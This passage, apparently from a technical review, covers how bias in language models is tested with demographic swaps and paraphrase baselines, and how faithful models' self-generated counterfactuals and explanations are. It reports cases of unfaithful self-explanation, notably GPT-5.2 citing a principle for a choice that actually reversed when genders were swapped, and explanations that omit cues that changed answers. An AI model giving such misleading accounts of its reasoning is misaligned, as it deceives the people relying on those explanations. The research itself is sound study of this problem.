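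A separate problem with the original measure, mutual information, is that it depends on how varied the answers are, as well as on how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. Someone who says "yes" to half the cases and changes a fifth of their answers after the edit, equally in both directions, scores 0.28 bits, while a model that says "yes" to 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.08. The models in MedPerturb recommended extra resources for nearly everyone and managing at home for almost nobody, so their low scores may partly reflect one-sided answers.

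Some of the same researchers later reached the same conclusion with more data. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 6,232 scenarios, five models and ten physicians, and measured accuracy against the physicians' majority view of the unedited case. To rule out edits that had changed the medical facts, they also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the edits lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 by 14.2, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. However, the physicians' stability is largely a result of how these cases were selected.

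All the edits in the later study change gender or tone, so it has no neutral paraphrase for comparison. The DeepSeek model's results suggest why one would help. Its accuracy in judging whether the patient needed a visit was 82.8% on the original texts and between 59.0% and 61.8% after each of the four edits. Because different edits lowered accuracy by similar amounts, the drop looks more like an effect of rewriting in general than of changing gender, although the tone edits covered only some of the datasets.

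### Can the method find a real effect?

A test that almost never finds an effect might be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked for this by swapping the patient's gender and asking the models "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the small model's answers and 96% of the large one's, far more than paraphrasing did. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. For the small model, one of the five measures gave a p-value just below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.046), and the other four showed no effect.

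A harder check used real biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 of them and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. They measured the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse", and used a regression to estimate how the swap changed this difference. Making the person female lowered it by about 0.5 in both models. If the two professions were equally likely before the swap, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

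However, few biographies are near even odds. The logit difference has a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changes the answer. For the larger model, gender swaps flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The bias is real and consistent, but it would seldom affect someone who sees only the final answer.

### Size and direction

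Like the divergence that Macar and colleagues used to score sentences, JSD and the flip rate ignore direction, so they can miss a consistent bias that is no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Suppose a model starts at even odds on every question. Changing the applicant's race always raises the log odds of "yes" by 1, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 half the time and lowers them by 1 the other half. All of these changes produce the same JSD, so the test finds no difference. But the average treatment effect is 1 for race and 0 for paraphrasing.

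This weakens another of the re-analyses. DiscrimEval, a benchmark published in 2023, tests whether a language model's yes-or-no decisions about a person depend on their age, race or gender. On its 70 scenarios with explicit demographic details, Yang and colleagues found that describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but the comparison ignored whether each shift was towards "yes" or "no". Comparing the average signed shifts would be a better test for discrimination.

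Paraphrases can also have an effect in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 study that used 50 clinical cases to test whether models would deny pain treatment to some groups more often than others. With GPT-2 Large, an old model from that study, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in three of them the model was more likely to deny treatment to Asian men. For four of the five, paraphrasing the text also changed the probability of denial significantly. Yang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences. But the versions for the two groups in each comparison came from the same template, so GPT-5.2's wording could not have caused a difference between them. GPT-2 may have responded to both the demographic details and the paraphrases.

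Swapping gender in both directions, as in the biographies, helps control for the effect of rewording itself. If rewording of any kind makes the model more likely to predict "professor", it does so for swaps to male and to female alike, and the regression cancels it out.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, also report direction. They gave five models 9,346 emergency cases as both a man and a woman, changing the first name along with the gender, and asked how urgent each case was. These figures for four of the models follow from the published flip rates and ratios:

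| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |

Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate, but its changes go against women nearly as often as against men. DeepSeek changes its answer much less often and shows the clearest bias against women. *EQUITRIAGE* has no paraphrase baseline, but a general sensitivity to rewording would not easily produce a ratio of more than two to one against women. When the gender changed but the name stayed the same, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57. Gemini's imbalance disappeared under this edit, so it depended on changing the name as well.

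### Why sampling noise is not enough

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran six models repeatedly on the same 16 clinical cases to measure the sampling noise in their answers. Between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of identical runs gave different answers, depending on the model. They also show how this noise adds to the flip rate. If the probability of "yes" is *p* before an edit and *q* after it, then for one answer to each version,

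expected flip rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The first two terms are the noise, averaged over the two versions. If the edit raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the noise is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the real effect adds only 0.01. A flip rate close to the noise level therefore doesn't show that a model is fair, and testing for bias requires a signed comparison.

Yang and colleagues checked whether controlling for sampling noise would have been enough in MedPerturb. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and tested whether the original and edited texts gave different distributions of answers. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 differed by more than sampling noise, including two gender swaps with the 70B model, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect against the paraphrase baseline. Reusing the same sampling noise for both versions has a similar limit, because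 it removes random differences but leaves the effects of wording.

The drop from 14 to 2 probably overstates what the paraphrases contribute. The noise test checked whether an edit had any effect, while the paraphrase test checked whether its effect was larger than a paraphrase's, which is harder to establish. The two tests also used different measures of the output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences.

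### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the baseline too demanding, which is a particular risk when the paraphrase has to match a large edit. The colourful version of the message about sneezing took 222 token changes, almost four times the number of tokens in the original. GPT-5.2's paraphrase made only 142 changes, but it added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asked whether to "consider this urgent". A model could reasonably answer that message differently. Of the 196 edits in MedPerturb that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within half a point of the intended size. Nearly all the gender swaps and removals had one, so their null results are more reliable.

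Tests on small samples can also miss real effects. For the small DeepSeek model on the 919 medical questions, the p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with gender swaps changing answers anywhere from about 2 points less often to 3 points more often than paraphrasing does. MedPerturb's sample was even smaller, with only 100 descriptions.

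A stronger null result needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin set in advance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), also by Young and Matthews, applies this test to 17 models, using the Q-Pain cases and six new ones. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction. For 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible in the first of the paper's two studies.

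In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Two rewordings of the instructions did not measurably change the difference between Black and white applicants, so a model's sensitivity to wording need not distort an average comparison between groups. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

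JSD is calculated from probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) warns that even when probabilities are available, those for the first token may not match the answer the model goes on to write. A researcher can instead sample many answers to each version and compare how often each answer occurs, but this takes much more computation.

Another option is to average over several wordings of each version, as Gat and colleagues did with restaurant reviews. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) does this for 15 kinds of emergency call and 11 models. Six kinds of call, all describing violence in progress, showed almost no difference between demographic groups. All the bias it measured came from the other nine, which lacked such clear signs of danger.

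## Asking a model to write counterfactuals for its own decisions

Suppose a language model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor can ask what would have to be different for the model to answer "low risk", and it might reply that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. This is a self-generated counterfactual, meaning that the model whose decision is being explained also writes the counterfactual. Getting one requires only one more message and no other software. But the reply is the model's prediction of its own behaviour, and the doctor can't tell from reading it whether the prediction is correct.

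### Testing the edit in a fresh context

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy introduced self-generated counterfactuals in 2024, along with the test usually used to check them. The model labels a text, then edits the text into a version it would have labelled differently. The researcher submits the edited text with the original question in a new conversation, and the counterfactual is valid if the model now returns the target label.

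The researcher has to ask for the edited text's label in a new conversation because the old one contains the model's first label, the target label and the model's statement that the edited text should get the target. In the old conversation, the model could return the target only because it matches that statement, even if it would give the edited text the first label when shown that text alone. The doctor also wants to know what the model would have answered if the pressure had been 110 from the start, before anyone asked for a counterfactual.

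Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested models of different families and sizes on several datasets. The models sometimes struggled to write counterfactuals, and when they succeeded, their own predictions often did not match the counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues cite this study as evidence that LLMs typically produce valid counterfactuals, but that reading seems generous. Their own experiments show that validity can be easy to achieve when there is no limit on how much the model can change.

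### How far the edits overshoot

Mayne and colleagues used the income table described earlier and two others like it. In these, the model judges whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. For every row, they compared the model's edit *c* with the nearest counterfactual *c\**:

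excess distance = d(x, c) − d(x, c\*)

Suppose the model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, but would predict one above $50,000 if the same person were 34. If this is the nearest counterfactual, its Gower's distance from the original is (4/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.03. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, the distance is (15/79 + 1/23)/2 ≈ 0.12. The excess distance is 0.09, so the edit overshoots by 9% of the largest distance in the table.

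The experiment tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt asked only for an edit that would change the answer, while the other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid edits.

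| Task | Valid, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With the first prompt, every edit by o3 was valid, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The model would price such a house above the limit, but a reader learns almost nothing from this edit about where the model's prediction crosses that limit.

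With the second prompt, most edits were instead too small to change the answer, so a doctor might hear that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the answer when it would not have. The models found the exact nearest counterfactual in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% with the first prompt.

An edit that overshoots can still be a useful starting point, because the original and the edit lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. If the model enlarges a house from 2,000 to 10,000 square feet and changes nothing else, halving the interval four times, with one query each time, narrows the location of a switch to a range of 500 square feet. When the edit changes several features, halving still finds a point on the boundary, but it may not be the point nearest the original.

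### Possible causes of the failure

The task would be impossible if the boundary moved from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues therefore asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, at temperature 1 to increase variation. The answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, so an unstable boundary explains few of the failures.

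Bad arithmetic is another possible cause. In a separate test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one by Gower's distance. The reasoning models were right in 98% to 100% of cases and the others in 58% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. Bad arithmetic may therefore explain some of the weaker models' failures, but o3 made no mistakes in this test and still failed to find most of the nearest counterfactuals. Rewording the request for a counterfactual in twenty ways did not help Llama 3.3 70B.

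Mayne and colleagues think the models fail because they don't predict their own behaviour. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought about house prices. The model compared distances competently but reasoned about what houses generally cost, often as if some other system would do the pricing. Telling it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. In one of these runs, it reasoned that removing 500 square feet from a 10,000-square-foot house might be enough because area is a significant factor in price, which anyone could have said without knowing anything about the model.

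The claim in the paper's title that LLMs don't know their own decision boundaries may be too harsh on o3. A model that aimed at the boundary and missed equally often on either side would produce valid edits about half the time. On the income task, 49.6% of o3's smallest edits were valid, with an average excess distance of 0.018, equivalent to less than three years of age. But excess distance leaves out the invalid edits, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, so those may have fallen far short. A model that always made a tiny change would also look accurate whenever the original lay next to the boundary.

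### Flip rates on reviews and sentence pairs

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The study appeared in September 2026, but the models date from 2024. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and decided whether a paragraph entails a statement.

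Larger models flipped their own labels far more often. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits fell on the words that people had marked as justifying the label:

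precision = edits inside the marked passages / all edits

If annotators marked *truly wonderful* in the example review, and the model changed *wonderful* to *dreadful* and *but* to *and*, the precision would be 1/2. The second change only keeps the sentence coherent, so careful editing can lower the score. A model that edited at random would score the share of the text that annotators marked, but the study does not report this baseline. The trend is still informative, since precision rose by about three points with each doubling in model size.

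The study compared three prompts. The plain one asks for the edit in a separate conversation. Another keeps the original decision and the edit in one conversation, and the last asks the model to list the words behind the label before editing. All three end with a test in a fresh context. These are averages over the ten models and both tasks, with closeness defined as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text:

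| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 62% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Same conversation | 65% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Words listed first | 63% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words first makes edits look more human but less faithful to the model. But on average, listing the words lowers the flip rate only in comparison with the same-conversation prompt. Compared with the plain prompt, it lowered the flip rate of the three largest Qwen models from 90% to 84% and raised that of the three smallest from 49% to 56%.

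They argue that the listed words reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. A simpler explanation for the large models is that the prompt lets the model change only words on its list. This keeps the edits small and close to obvious evidence, but also rules out some edits that would have worked. The guided version of FIZLE, which used almost the same instructions, had a similar effect on an external generator.

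### Why the two studies disagree about size

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model they tested, produced valid minimal edits about as often as o3 on income and heart disease, although o3 was well ahead on houses. Part of the disagreement disappears when we look at where the gains in the other study occur. These are the Qwen flip rates, averaged over both tasks and all three prompts:

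| Parameters | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | 32% | 45% | 79% | 83% | 92% | 90% |

Most of the improvement comes below 14 billion parameters, and there is none between 32 and 72 billion. Seven of the ten models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested are smaller than any model of known size in the other study. In the size range that both studies cover, larger models do not perform much better in either study.

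The distance measures also make the two tasks very different. A model can reverse a review's meaning with a one-word edit and still get a high closeness score, but in a table every extra year of age or 500 square feet adds to the distance, so the model has to identify where its answer changes to keep the edit small. The closeness scores of around 0.75 to 0.80 don't show whether a smaller edit would have worked, because nobody knows the nearest counterfactual for a film review.

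Finally, general knowledge helps more with reviews than with house prices. A model that can write a clearly negative review will usually also label it negative, as most readers would. People don't agree in this way about exactly which houses cost more than $1.5 million, so the model can't infer its own boundary from how others would answer.

The plain prompt in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues refers to what "the classifier" would predict, without indicating that the classifier is the model itself. Its flip rate of 62% therefore shows how well a model edits for an unnamed classifier that happens to share its weights. Keeping the original decision in the conversation raised the rate by less than four points. A better test of self-knowledge would run other models on the same edited texts. If their predictions flipped just as often, the edits would show skill at changing a text's meaning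 rather than self-knowledge.

### Explanations in words from newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a related task. The models explained their decisions in ordinary words and did not write counterfactuals. Five other models then had to predict each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The cases came mostly from real tables about health, work and money, and differed from the original in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

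gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 76% to 84%, the gain is 0.08/0.24, or a third of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that size stops helping once models reach a modest level of ability, which fits the way the Qwen2.5 flip rates flattened.

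Some explanations were seriously misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to make the car swerve. For GPT-5.2, 7.7% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model.

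These results are compatible with the poor counterfactuals reported in 2025. An explanation that names blood pressure as decisive can help someone predict the answer for a very different patient, even if the model cannot identify the pressure at which its answer changes. Finding the nearest counterfactual requires that threshold.

### Training a model to predict itself

Ordinary training does little to teach a model how it would answer in another conversation. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to teach this directly to Tulu-2, an older model family based on Llama 2. For each text, they found the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's label. They then had the model suggest a replacement that favoured its second most likely label, and used the result as a training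 example.

For the 13-billion-parameter version, training raised the flip rate of one-word edits from 30% to 60% on tweets and from 5% to 42% on news topics, but lowered it from 24% to 19% on sentence pairs. In a check on 1,000 tweets, only 44% of the constructed training examples had flipped the label. Discarding the failures before training would be an obvious improvement.

A model may also learn what affects its answers without mentioning it in its explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words or user opinions into questions. For example, adding *secretly* to a story about someone finishing a colleague's report might change the model's answer about the motive. Training on labelled examples taught 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, with a correlation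 of up to about 0.66 between predicted and actual changes. Their written explanations still often left out insertions that had changed the answer. Rewarding the models for mentioning an insertion exactly when it had changed the answer produced a similar correlation between mentions and actual changes. This improvement carried over to new datasets, but only weakly, if at all, from one kind of insertion to the other.

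Training can change the behaviour a model is learning to describe, which makes the training labels out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the model's explanations can still match its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a hint or other cue, using labels collected before training, and penalised changes in its ordinary answers. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

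*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed on whether such a model draws on information about itself that an outsider lacks. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same data. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also found a small advantage. A model's own explanation gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than an explanation from a different model that had chosen the same answer. However, two models can choose the same answer for different reasons, so the other model's explanation may not have matched the first model's reasons.

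Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, which used edits to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers' program renamed the parameters from *max* and *min* to *a* and *b*, the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The researchers trained models on thousands of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on new kinds of prompts. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned from data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. On held-out edits, the models trained on their own behaviour also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on their behaviour and saw only the same conversations.
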